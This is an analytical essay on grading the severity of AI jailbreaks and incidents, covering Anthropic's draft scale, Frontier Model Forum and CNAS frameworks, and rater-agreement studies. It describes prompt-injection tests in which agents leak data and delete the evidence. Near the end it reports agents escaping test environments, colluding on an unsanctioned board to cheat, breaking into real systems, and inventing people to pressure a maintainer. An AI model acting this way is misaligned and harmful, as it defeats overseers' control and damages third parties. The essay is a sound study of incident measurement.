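Anthropic uses a similar baseline to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It aims to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It treats finding the rest as low-risk because defenders benefit from knowing what to repair. When a rival releases a better model, some tasks therefore become less serious under both the safeguards and the scale.

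Grading a jailbreak by what it adds to tools people can already get is sensible for someone deciding what to fix this week, since there is little point in rushing to stop one model from doing what a free scanner does. But it makes the level a poor guide to how much danger people are in. Jailbreaks of one model can fall from High to None because dangerous abilities have become easy to get elsewhere. Relative poverty measures can mislead in a similar way. If a country counts households as poor when they earn less than 60% of the median income, a recession that lowers the median can reduce the number of poor households without anyone having more money.

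A related problem arises when several models have the same weakness. Suppose four companies sell equally capable models, and researchers find a jailbreak for each that produces the same dangerous exploit. If jailbroken rivals count as existing tools, the first finding might be Critical and the next three would be CJS-0, since each adds nothing to what attackers already have. Yet attackers would lose the ability only if all four companies fixed their models. Anthropic's description of the axis doesn't specify whether a rival model counts as it normally behaves or as it behaves once jailbroken, and the other companies have an interest in the answer.

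All labs can apply the same CJS rules, but a CJS-3 from this year and a CJS-3 from three years ago would refer to different baselines. The MIT tracker doesn't have this problem because its definitions are fixed, so a death in 2021 counts the same as a death in 2026. A collector comparing CJS grades from different years would need the date of each grade and a list of the models and tools behind it. Anthropic named the models it used for the Amazon finding, which is a good precedent.

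### Whether the scale considers deployment

None of the four axes covers where a company has deployed the model. Suppose two products run on the same model, a shop's chatbot that can only answer questions and a coding agent that can run commands on a company's network. The same jailbreak works on both. If raters grade the technique for the model as a whole, it gets one level, although an attacker could do much more with the coding agent. The scale has no equivalent of CVSS's environmental metrics.

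Many of the tasks Anthropic classes as high-risk are part of security professionals' daily work. Elsewhere in the same post, it says that legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authority. It plans to keep blocking these tasks until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are trustworthy. The user's identity therefore matters in deciding what the classifiers should block, but the scale for grading jailbreaks has no axis for it.

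This omission is easier to defend for jailbreaks than it would be for the invented drug dose. The hospital's patients didn't choose how the hospital deployed its tool, but someone who jailbreaks a public model to attack a third party can choose the deployment, and will normally choose the least restricted one. It is reasonable to grade the jailbreak for that deployment, much as CVSS scores a vulnerability for the reasonable worst case.

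The argument fails when attackers can't choose. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted organisations, so few people could have used a jailbreak of it even if the technique were public. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can learn the technique, not whether the attacker can reach the model, so it wouldn't reflect this limit. A bank that builds a product on a model would also have to work out separately what a jailbreak would do in that product.

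CNAS proposed four axes of its own on June 26, four days before Anthropic first described the CJS criteria. They overlap a great deal:

| What a rater needs to know | CJS draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unlocked abilities are | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How much the technique works on | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one domain or across several |
| How hard it is to turn into an attack | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
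| Who can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| What kind of use it works in | No separate axis | Depth |

Of the CNAS axes, depth comes closest to deployment context. It separates jailbreaks that work for a single exchange, those that last through a longer conversation, and those that work while the model acts on its own over a long task. The last kind is more relevant to the coding agent than to the shop's chatbot. CNAS also wants the government to do the grading, which the labs' draft leaves open. Still, the two proposals suggest that people on different sides of such a dispute could agree fairly easily on what to measure, though agreeing on how much each factor should count is probably harder.

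### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies developing the most advanced AI models, published its own framework for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens it to CVSS and names three criteria: capability gains, scope, and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match the first three CJS axes. "Deploy" here refers to an attacker using the jailbreak, not to where a company runs its model. The list is too short to show whether the Forum dropped discoverability or merged it with ease of deployment.

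A clearer change is that the Forum now runs the process, whereas Anthropic itself collected comments on the earlier draft. The Forum is taking public comments until December 21, 2026, and will review them in consultation with its members before issuing an updated version. It also plans to revise the framework as researchers discover new jailbreaks and understand them better. Such revisions are hard to avoid in a young field, but they mean grades will need a version number as well as a date.

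The Forum had six members in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic had named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as partners in its own draft, so the Forum offers a way to involve Meta and OpenAI too. Membership does not commit a company to grading every finding or publishing the grades. Nvidia, Cohere, Apple and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2.7, were not members.

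Moonshot's absence matters because its models help set the baseline for measuring capability gain. Anthropic used Kimi K2.7, among other models, to argue that the Amazon finding was minor. If Moonshot releases a stronger model with weaker safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 will be rated less severe under the CJS rules, even though Moonshot never agreed to those rules.

The companies have had little time to use the Forum's framework, and its text may change after the comment period. Anthropic says that for the most severe jailbreaks under its own levels, it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, and that it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Other developers may have fewer reports to grade, since only OpenAI and Anthropic give researchers any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Gleave.

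### One kind of weakness in one domain

These companies compete for the same customers, but they drafted a common scale within weeks of the dispute. Agreement was easier because they all sell general-purpose models, they worry about the same attackers, and any of them could face export controls like the ones that took Fable 5 offline. They also had to agree only about cybersecurity. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) described an emerging consensus that developers' safety frameworks should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well as advanced cyber threats. The CJS draft provides no way to compare a jailbreak that helps someone break into a server with one that helps someone make a weapon.

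The CJS scale also leaves out many other incidents. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud, scams or cryptocurrency theft, so the criminal who clones a grandson's voice would be out of scope. The invented drug dose would have no CJS level either, because nobody bypassed a safeguard to produce it.

A jailbreak is a weakness, not a harm. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about dangers to their models. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks under vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, and puts the people who might exploit them in a separate category. Neither Anthropic nor CNAS describes anyone harmed by the Amazon finding, so in the OECD's terms it was at most a hazard.

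A CJS-1 jailbreak that criminals use for a year may hurt far more people than a CJS-4 jailbreak that a researcher reports privately and the company fixes the same day. If a regulator added up each company's CJS levels, the company that paid the most researchers to look for jailbreaks could easily have the worst total.

Anthropic blurs this distinction in its example of the most severe class, a jailbreak that somebody is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banking systems. That would justify the fastest response, but the damage is a separate incident, and none of the four axes records whether it has happened.

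## Whether different raters give the same grade

A severity scale is shared only if the people who use it usually give the same incident the same grade. Suppose two labs follow the same rules for grading jailbreaks, but one scores a finding 0 for capability gain and the other scores it 3. A collector who receives both grades is hardly better off than if each lab had used its own scale.

Agreement alone doesn't make a scale good. If a regulator told everyone to grade AI incidents by the number of words in the report, raters would agree almost perfectly, but the grades would have little to do with harm. Researchers distinguish reliability, which is how closely raters agree, from validity, which is whether a grade measures what it is supposed to measure. They can test reliability by having several raters grade the same incidents, but validity is harder to test because nobody has an independent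 record of how severe an incident was.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same grade, but it can mislead if most cases belong in one level. *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers of prisoners' medical records agreed about whether avoidable harm had occurred in 92.9% of 3,447 cases. But harm was rare, and two people who each reported it in a random 4% of cases would also agree about 92% of the time.

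Kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The prison reviewers' kappa was only 0.12. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual interpretation: up to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, and above 0.80 is almost perfect.

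Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a one-level gap between two raters lowers it as much as a four-level gap. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The common version squares the distance between grades, so a gap of four levels counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Squaring also assumes that the levels are equally spaced, the same assumption that caused trouble when people averaged grades.

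Krippendorff's alpha compares the raters' disagreement with what would result from handing out the same grades at random:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even if some skip incidents, and it has a version for ordinal scales. A negative alpha means that raters disagree more than chance would predict.

### Three AI judges and a seven-level scale

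AI judges can agree very closely about what an AI agent did. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested agents in a simulated office with email, a calendar and a file store. The agents' data contained planted text meant to make them carry out an attacker's orders. A program with fixed rules then graded 410 episodes from L0 to L6, based on whether the agent's actions could be undone, whether they reached anyone besides the user, and whether they gave somebody new privileges.

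Three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) graded 188 of the episodes by reading a plain list of the agent's actions, without seeing the program's grades. Alpha among the three was 0.91, and each matched the program's grade in 86% to 97% of episodes. The last column below counts the 188 episodes by the program's grade.

| Level | What the agent did | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
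| L0 | Nothing harmful | 94 |
| L1 | Tried something harmful, but a control blocked it | 0 |
| L2 | Something reversible that affected only the user | 0 |
| L3 | Something irreversible that affected only the user | 11 |
| L4 | Something that reached another person, an outside address or shared data | 79 |
| L5 | Expanded somebody's privileges, for example by sharing a file | 1 |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions that escalated | 3 |

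The 0.91 is less impressive given the spread of grades in the table. L0 and L4 account for 173 of the 188 episodes, so judges usually only had to decide whether the agent had sent something to the attacker. Judges who can do this might still struggle to separate neighbouring levels, and the sample had no L1 or L2 episodes to test them on. All 94 harmful episodes also came from one model, GPT-4o mini, which faced the same five attack goals repeatedly.

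The judges also gave all three L6 chains an L4. In a typical chain, the agent sends private content to the attacker and then deletes the sent message. Alpha counts these episodes as agreement because the judges all gave the same grade. Comparing each judge with the program would hardly reveal the problem either, because a judge who graded the other 185 episodes perfectly would still have a weighted kappa of 0.99.

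The judges may not have been wrong. They were asked for the "single worst outcome", which suggests looking for one act. The definition of L6 also requires severity to rise from step to step. In Owiredu-Ashley's own table of tools, sending content to an outsider is L4 and deleting an email is L3, so severity seems to fall from the first step to the second. A high alpha doesn't rule out a dispute about what the top level means.

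The levels describe types of action rather than amounts of harm, so raters could easily agree on grades that most people would think were the wrong way round. For example, an attacker getting an agent to share the lunch menu with an outsider is L5, a more severe grade than the L3 for getting it to delete the only copy of a user's thesis.

Every episode took place in the same office, so deployment context could hardly cause disagreement. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that whether an action is reversible depends on its surroundings. Adding text to a file counts as irreversible in this office because the file store keeps no old versions. If it kept them, the same action would fall from L3 to L2. Somebody has to write a new table of tools for each setting, and the 0.91 is no evidence that two people writing such tables would agree.

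### Grading real incidents from public reports

The three judges had a complete record of every action, but people who grade real AI incidents often have only a few news articles. The MIT tracker's language model works from the same material. Mylius found that the model's grades differed from human grades in about 20% of incidents. The differences were more common in qualitative categories, where the grade depends on how a report describes the harm, than in categories with numbers. Some were much larger than one or two points, and he traced some of these to sparse or inconsistent reports.

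Mylius calls this check preliminary, and the 80% agreement is hard to interpret without a correction for chance. Most incidents in the tracker's later data are at the lowest level for direct financial harm, so a grader who gave every incident that level would match a flawless human 78% of the time in that category. Mylius also doesn't report how often two humans would have agreed. If they too differed on a fifth of incidents, we could hardly expect the model to do better.

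### Professionals who score the same flaw

CVSS offers better evidence about human raters, since many people use it at work and FIRST publishes detailed guidance. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 professional users each score four flaws from a set of eight. They picked common types of flaw and focused on metrics that experts had called contentious, so their results probably overstate how much raters disagree in general. But they also avoided the metrics that depend most on context, which should have made agreement easier.

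Raters still disagreed. They split about 60 to 40 on Scope, which concerns damage beyond the flawed component, for all five flaws where Wunder and colleagues examined it. One flaw let an attacker hide malicious code in a web page, where it would run whenever somebody visited. FIRST's published examples treat the visit as an action the victim must take, but only 58% of raters scored it that way. One participant chose a metric value arbitrarily to get a low final score.

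Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed with two new ones. Of these people, 68% changed the severity rating of at least one flaw. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) fell in a different severity band. Two raters would probably not agree with each other more often than each agrees with their own earlier ratings.

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) offers a closer parallel to several labs grading one incident. It compares the CVSS scores that the NVD and another organisation, often the software's maker, gave to the same 44,180 flaws. For 73% of the 266 organisations, the organisation and the NVD scored the median flaw differently on at least one of the eight base metrics.

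Not all of these differences are mistakes. Some organisations distribute other people's software with extra protections switched on, which can make a flaw harder to exploit in their version. Their lower score and the NVD's higher score for the original may then both be right. We can't tell from a low kappa whether raters were careless or were grading different deployments. Zhang and colleagues also found that disagreement was strongly related to which side published first. This suggests that the second scorer sometimes followed the first. If so, some of the agreement isn't independent.

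Two scales may show no agreement when they measure different things. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw. It sorted both sets of scores into bins and found a kappa of 0.00 and an alpha of −0.45. This can happen without any error, because attackers may ignore a severe flaw. Two companies that each define "critical" in their own way could get similar results for the same reason.

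Raters agreed much more in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people from universities and industry scored 25 possible attacks, using CVSS's base metrics and ten more factors about AI agents. Each rater first practised on two examples, and every question specified how the payment system was set up. A formula calculated the severity band from each rater's answers, so two raters could disagree on several metrics and still get the same band.

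Pairs of raters agreed on the band 92% of the time. Alpha was 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. Gwet's AC2, which also corrects for chance but is less affected when most cases get the same grade, was 0.98. A company advertising its scale and a critic of it could therefore quote very different figures from the same ratings, so a claim of "high agreement" means little without the name of the measure and the number of cases at each level.

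### Adverse events in hospitals

Doctors who run drug trials have to grade adverse events, meaning any harm to a patient during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. They often use a five-grade scale from mild to death. In *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, Salaets, Lacaze-Masmonteil and colleagues (2023) tested whether a version written for newborns would make grading more consistent.

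Two observers at each of four hospitals, in Belgium, Japan, Canada and the United States, independently graded 60 events. For the first 30, they used only the general definitions from a cancer-trial scale. They then had half an hour of training and graded 30 other events with the newborn scale, which has specific criteria for 35 common diagnoses and a general table for everything else.

Salaets and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in grades that comes from differences between events rather than between raters. Like weighted kappa, it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

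| Type of event | Same grade, first phase | Same grade, second phase | ICC, first phase | ICC, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67 of 120 | 76 of 120 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Diagnoses with their own criteria in the newborn scale | 50 of 85 | 57 of 86 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Everything else | 17 of 35 | 19 of 34 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The overall improvement was small, but agreement rose clearly where raters had specific criteria. For example, a pause in breathing is grade 1 if it ends by itself, and grade 4 includes a pause that requires an urgent breathing tube. The general table instead grades events by whether they required "minor" or "major" changes in care. Exact agreement on the events without specific criteria rose slightly while their ICC fell by half, probably because more pairs of ratings were two grades apart. With only 34 such events, a few large disagreements could have had a big effect.

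The two observers in each pair worked at the same hospital, so the study can't show whether observers in Kawasaki and Calgary mean the same thing by "severe". Salaets and colleagues note that close colleagues may share intuitions that outsiders lack. The criteria also refer to treatment, so if one hospital inserts breathing tubes sooner than another, its babies could get higher grades for the same pause in breathing, even if raters within each hospital agree.

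UHC, which ran an incident-reporting tool for American hospitals, tested agreement across organisations. According to *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015), it sent written scenarios to 921 safety and quality managers at 89 organisations, and later surveyed a larger group about a revised scale. Kappa was 0.51 for the first version and 0.47 for the second. In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of respondents chose the same grade. Respondents using the revised scale had trouble telling moderate harm from mild or severe harm. The AI judges rarely had to separate neighbouring levels like these.

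Lee and colleagues asked 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals to grade nine similar scenarios, and the overall kappa was 0.21. The nurses agreed most about surgery on the wrong part of the body, which 71% put in the top grade. For a mislabelled specimen, 38% chose moderate harm, 23% severe harm and 36% the top grade. The harm from a mislabelled specimen depends on what happens next, since the patient might only need a second test or might get somebody else's treatment. Raters have to imagine the outcome, much as they would if an AI invented a drug dose and nobody recorded whether it was used.

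Even if a hospital trained its staff to agree perfectly on grades, many patients could still disagree with them. *Getting the whole story* compares staff and patient reports of the same events. Of 78 events that patients reported as causing major harm or death, staff had reported 69% as a near miss, no harm or low harm. Some of these patients described longer-term effects or blamed the hospital for outcomes that staff didn't attribute to it, so we can't tell from the gap who was right.

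### What goes with agreement

Raters agree more when the outcome is easy to observe or count, as with deaths in CSET's annotations, the numerical categories in Mylius's spot checks and the wrong-site surgery. Such outcomes help raters less with AI incidents than with surgery, because many AI incidents involve discrimination, false information or damage to trust, which have no agreed units of measurement.

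Specific criteria and worked examples also seem to help. The best evidence is from the newborn study, where agreement improved most when raters had criteria for the particular diagnosis. In the CVSS study, people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, though they may simply have been more careful. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference. Attending FIRST's course didn't either, but so few participants had attended that a benefit could have gone unnoticed. On the revised harm scale, however, experienced hospital managers agreed somewhat more than other raters, with a kappa of 0.58.

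For AI incidents, this suggests writing separate criteria for common types, such as false medical advice or leaked conversations, instead of one general table. But somebody must then decide whether a 3 for medical advice is as bad as a 3 for a leak. The MIT scale has the same difficulty with its columns.

The strongest results for AI also came from a single setting. Owiredu-Ashley used one simulated office, and the payment study specified the system's setup in every question. These choices make sense for testing whether a definition is clear, but they can't settle whether grades that depend on context can still be compared, because the researchers fixed the context before anyone started grading.

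### The same incidents, graded by several labs

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this, in which several labs independently grade the same AI incidents. UHC's survey is a good model for one. A neutral organiser could choose 100 incidents, with enough at every level that nobody could score well by always guessing the most common level. The incidents should include near misses, chains of actions, and the same error in several deployments, such as the wrong dose in the hospital tool, the tutor and the novel-writing app.

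Two people from each of five labs would grade every incident without seeing anyone else's answers. One rater at each lab would get only a description of the event, and the other would also get the five deployment facts that the collector used to regrade the wrong dose. The organiser would have to swap these roles between incidents and add more raters to measure agreement within a lab.

If giving raters the facts about deployment greatly improves agreement between labs, missing context was the main problem, and better reporting forms could fix much of it. If raters still disagree when they have all the facts, the definitions are probably too vague or the raters value harms differently. Raters may also agree with their colleagues but not with people at other labs, as could happen with the pairs of observers in the newborn study. That would mean each lab had come to interpret the shared definitions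 in its own way.

The organiser should also include raters from hospitals, regulators and groups that represent affected users. Labs that employ similar people and train similar models might agree with one another for the same reason that the three AI judges agreed about the escalating chains.

Such a study would take about 670 hours of work, or less than a working week for each rater, if four raters at each of five labs spent twenty minutes per incident. The Frontier Model Forum could start with jailbreaks, since its members already have a draft framework and plan to revise it.

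## Harm done, harm that was possible and harm that accumulates

Raters with the same facts and the same definitions will still disagree if one grades what an error did and another grades what it could have done. For example, the hospital called the wrong drug dose a warning because its pharmacists catch such errors most weeks, while the collector put it at level 3 out of 5 because a patient could have died. They had the same context, since both knew about the pharmacists, but they disagreed about whether a grade should measure realised harm (the harm that happened) or possible harm (the harm that could plausibly have happened). Some raters also consider accumulated harm, the total of many small harms that nobody would report individually.

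### Realised harm, possible harm and luck

The earlier formula h(e, c) made harm depend only on the error and its deployment context, but harm also depends on luck, such as which pharmacist was on duty. Adding a variable u for luck makes the formula h(e, c, u).

Realised harm is the value for the u that occurred. A grader can read it from the outcome. If one patient died, for example, the physical harm is level 3 whether the hospital employs one pharmacist or ten. Possible harm is the value for some other u that could easily have occurred instead. Nobody observed that outcome, so the grader has to work it out and can't do that without knowing c.

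Suppose two hospitals each have 40 wrong doses in draft prescriptions, and the pharmacists at both catch all 40. The first hospital's pharmacists catch 99.9% of such errors on average, so they had a 96% chance of catching every one. The second hospital's pharmacists catch 95%, so they had only a 13% chance. Both hospitals get the lowest grade for realised harm, even though the second avoided harm largely by luck. A regulator who saw only those grades probably wouldn't learn of the difference until somebody died.

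To grade possible harm, the grader must choose which facts to change. She could imagine a tired pharmacist, no pharmacist at all, or a thousand drafts instead of forty. If she changes enough, almost any error becomes a catastrophe. A workable rule is to remove only whatever stopped the harm and leave everything else as it was. She still has to judge how likely that safeguard was to fail.

Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Compensating victims or comparing companies' records requires a measure of realised harm, while deciding which system to fix first requires a measure of possible harm. A reporting form could have a box for each.

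### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, tried to write rules that cover both. Their framework is for deciding when an AI incident needs a response from several countries. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Did an AI system play a causal part?
2. Is the incident in scope, or does it fall under an exclusion such as military use?
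3. Is it one of three dangers that call for immediate escalation? These are expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a system that has evaded its developer's control.
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related events?
5. Has it done harm at level 4 or 5 in any category of the MIT scale?
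6. Is the harm crossing borders?
7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure happen elsewhere?

The assessor finally escalates the incident, discards it or issues an alert. Criterion 5 covers harm that occurred, and criterion 8 covers harm that was possible. A near miss under criterion 8 leads only to an alert, however severe the harm could have been.

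Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

| Incident | Severity | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage in several countries | 4 | Escalate | Realised harm |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent | 3 | Escalate | Harm across borders |
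| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | 2 to 3, possibly 4 to 5 | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm | 3 in the text, 4 in the appendix | Escalate | Harm across borders |
| A coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer | 2 to 3, possibly 4 to 5 | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Not graded | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
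| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | 5 (estimate) | Discard | Out of scope |
| A developer allegedly didn't report a user's violent chats before a school shooting | Not graded | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with generative AI | 4 to 5 | Escalate | Realised harm |
| The same campaign seeded AI training data with disinformation | 4 to 5 | Escalate | Realised harm |

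The severity of realised harm decided only three of the ten cases, and two of those three belong to one Russian campaign. Gomez and colleagues assessed the poisoning of training data separately because the harm came about differently. That is reasonable for a test, but it makes one of the five escalations partly a second assessment of the same events.

A result alone is also a poor guide to severity. The assessors discarded the military case, although it had the highest estimated severity of the ten. Gomez and colleagues suggest that there may need to be a way to refer such cases elsewhere.

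The people who wrote the criteria also applied them, and they accept that other assessors might decide differently. They often gave a range such as 2 to 3, so even one team didn't always settle on a single level. The exercise is better evidence of gaps in the criteria than of whether several countries would reach the same results.

### What the exposed database could have done

In January 2026, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, had left its database open. Within three minutes, its researchers had access to about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, which work like passwords for software. Some of the agents could use financial accounts. Moltbook closed the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

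Gomez and colleagues put the realised harm at level 2 or 3 and the possible harm at 4 or 5. To get the higher figure, they changed only who found the database first. They also tried variants, including one in which Moltbook had more users and its agents had wider permissions. They would have escalated that version instead of issuing an alert.

Gomez and colleagues considered "deployment environment structure" as a criterion and rejected it. They use the term mainly for how tightly systems depend on each other, who can see what, and how fast events move. This is narrower than deployment context, which also includes the number of users and the agents' permissions. They argue that no comparable field uses the criterion to decide on escalation during triage, and that assessors wouldn't have the information in time. They also rejected the affected sector as a criterion, because level 4 harm in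 farming needs the same assessment as level 4 harm in finance.

Leaving out the sector is right for realised harm, because the definitions are fixed. But an assessor needs deployment facts to apply criterion 8, because whether a near miss could have reached level 4 depends on how many people use the system and what it can act on. The assessors used such facts for Moltbook, even though none of their criteria lists them.

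CVSS is a partial counterexample to the claim about other fields, because its environmental metrics help an organisation decide what to fix first, which is a kind of triage. But CVSS grades flaws, while Gomez and colleagues were thinking of officials dealing with an incident in progress. Most organisations also apparently leave the environmental metrics blank, which supports the worry that the information won't be there when somebody needs it.

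Another part of the same paper offers a solution. Every year, countries report to the World Health Organization on their capacity to handle disease outbreaks, so the information exists before an outbreak starts. Gomez and colleagues want countries to do the same for AI incidents. For each important deployment, companies could likewise file in advance the five facts that the collector used to regrade the wrong dose. An assessor would then only need to find out what had changed.

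### When small harms add up

Around January 2026, thousands of people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people and post them on X, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations. Gomez and colleagues report that the case reached level 3 in several categories but never level 4. They found the same for psychological harm from chatbots, despite reports of deaths and hospital stays. Both cases escalated only because the harm crossed borders.

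Their paper isn't consistent about this. Elsewhere they rate the images together at level 4 or 5 and credit the severity criterion with catching the case. The appendix gives a combined level of 4 for psychological harm, which should have been enough to escalate the case without considering borders. Their difficulty is understandable, because the scale has thresholds for deaths and money but none for the number of humiliating images, or the amount of distress, that would reach level 4.

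Money is easier to add up, but the grade still depends on how the grader counts. Suppose a scammer uses a voice-cloning tool to take $900 from each of 100 people every month. Under the anchors in the Delphi study, each theft is level 1, a month of thefts ($90,000) is level 2, and a year of thefts ($1.08 million) is level 3. A company could therefore report 1,200 negligible incidents for the same year in which a critic would report one substantial incident.

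Someone therefore has to decide which events belong together and over what period. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model, involve different models behaving in the same way, or arise in similar deployments. Their time windows run from 30 to 90 days, while European financial rules allow six months for related computer failures. Both would have been too short for the Russian campaign, since investigators linked some of its parts months or years later and Gomez and colleagues' framework has no way to reopen a closed window. The groupings are also based on what AI systems have in common rather than on who is behind an incident. Intelligence analysts and journalists connected the campaign's parts, most of which left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's data.

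Another disadvantage of totals is that they grow with the number of users. Gomez and colleagues report that OpenAI estimates about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as signs of psychosis or mania. A chatbot with five million users and a rate of 0.7% would have 35,000 such users. Its total would be far lower but its rate would be ten times as high, and a parent choosing between the two products would want to know the rate.

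The figure of 500,000 also includes people who would have been ill anyway, and a company that sees only conversations can't tell which ones they are. Gomez and colleagues accept that nobody can determine this for individuals, and suggest checking whether a particular pattern of conversation leads to harm more often than a baseline rate. Until somebody does that, a grade based on the 500,000 would describe possible harm, even though the figure looks like a count of people harmed by a chatbot.

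### Harms that never stop

Psychological harm from chatbots has no start or end date, which makes it hard to handle in any system built around incidents. A chatbot used worldwide will nearly always be doing some harm in more than one country, so an assessor would have to escalate it permanently. If she ignored the harm because it was nothing new, she could fail to notice it getting worse.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI companies copy banks, which expect some fraud every month and raise an alarm when losses exceed an agreed limit. The companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI counts users with signs of a mental health problem, while Anthropic researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's sense of reality or judgement, and found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Because the two companies counted different things, their figures can't be used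 to tell whose product is safer.

A limit based on each company's past record would also favour companies that started badly, because a chatbot with a consistently high rate of harm would never trigger an alarm. Combining a warning for sudden increases with a fixed ceiling for every company would be better. According to Gomez and colleagues, the Bank of England requires something close to a ceiling when it makes firms define the point at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. Somebody would still have to decide how much psychological harm is tolerable, and a company that decides this alone has an obvious conflict of interest.

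### Adjusting grades for vulnerable people

The same output can do very different harm to different people. A chatbot that encourages a delusion is more dangerous to someone with psychosis than to someone who finds it funny. Gomez and colleagues found no severity scale or escalation threshold that accounts for this difference. In the Grok case, nearly 10% of the content one research group recovered showed children in sexual activities, but the assessors had to give it the same level as images of adults.

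They therefore propose raising the grade when the victims are vulnerable. AI companies already estimate some users' ages and look for signs of a mental health crisis, and could use this information in grading. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) note that no practical mechanism for this exists yet.

Raising an incident's grade because the user was vulnerable is more useful for possible harm than for realised harm. If a company knows only that its chatbot encouraged delusions in a user with signs of psychosis, those signs are evidence that serious harm was likely. But if the user was hospitalised, the hospital stay already reflects his vulnerability, so raising the grade further would count it twice.

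Most people think a sexual image of a child is a graver wrong than a similar image of an adult, whatever its measurable effects, and the law treats it as more serious. A separate category expresses this better than an adjustment does. The current MIT scale has one, but the ten-category version that Gomez and colleagues used did not. Information about accounts wouldn't have helped much here either, because the children in the pictures may not have had accounts.

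Raising the grade of every pensioner's loss by one level would overstate small losses. It is sensible to move the $9,000 loss from level 1 to level 2, but the same rule would move a $100 loss to level 2, as if the pensioner had lost at least $10,000. A grader could instead adjust the amount before converting it to a level, much as CVSS multiplies an impact before calculating a score. If each dollar a pensioner lost counted as three, the $9,000 would become $27,000 and reach level 2, while the $100 would become $300 and stay at level 1. The choice of three is a value judgement, but everyone could see it and dispute it.

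### Three accidents during hacking tests

Within about two weeks in 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI models had acted against real outside systems or people during tests of the models' hacking ability. The events were similar enough to compare, but each organisation described their seriousness differently.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. It later published a technical report on what the models reached. It also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that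 about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided it.

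The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) followed in early August. It had given the models internet access on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in the worst case an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the models reached | Parts of Hugging Face's production systems, some other companies' services, and OpenAI's own research systems | Production systems of three organisations | Public services such as GitHub, and real people who used them |
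| Harm reported | Agents ran code on 41 production machines, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories | Models took credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data, and a malicious package ran on 15 real systems | None found, though some actions had a "limited real-world effect" |
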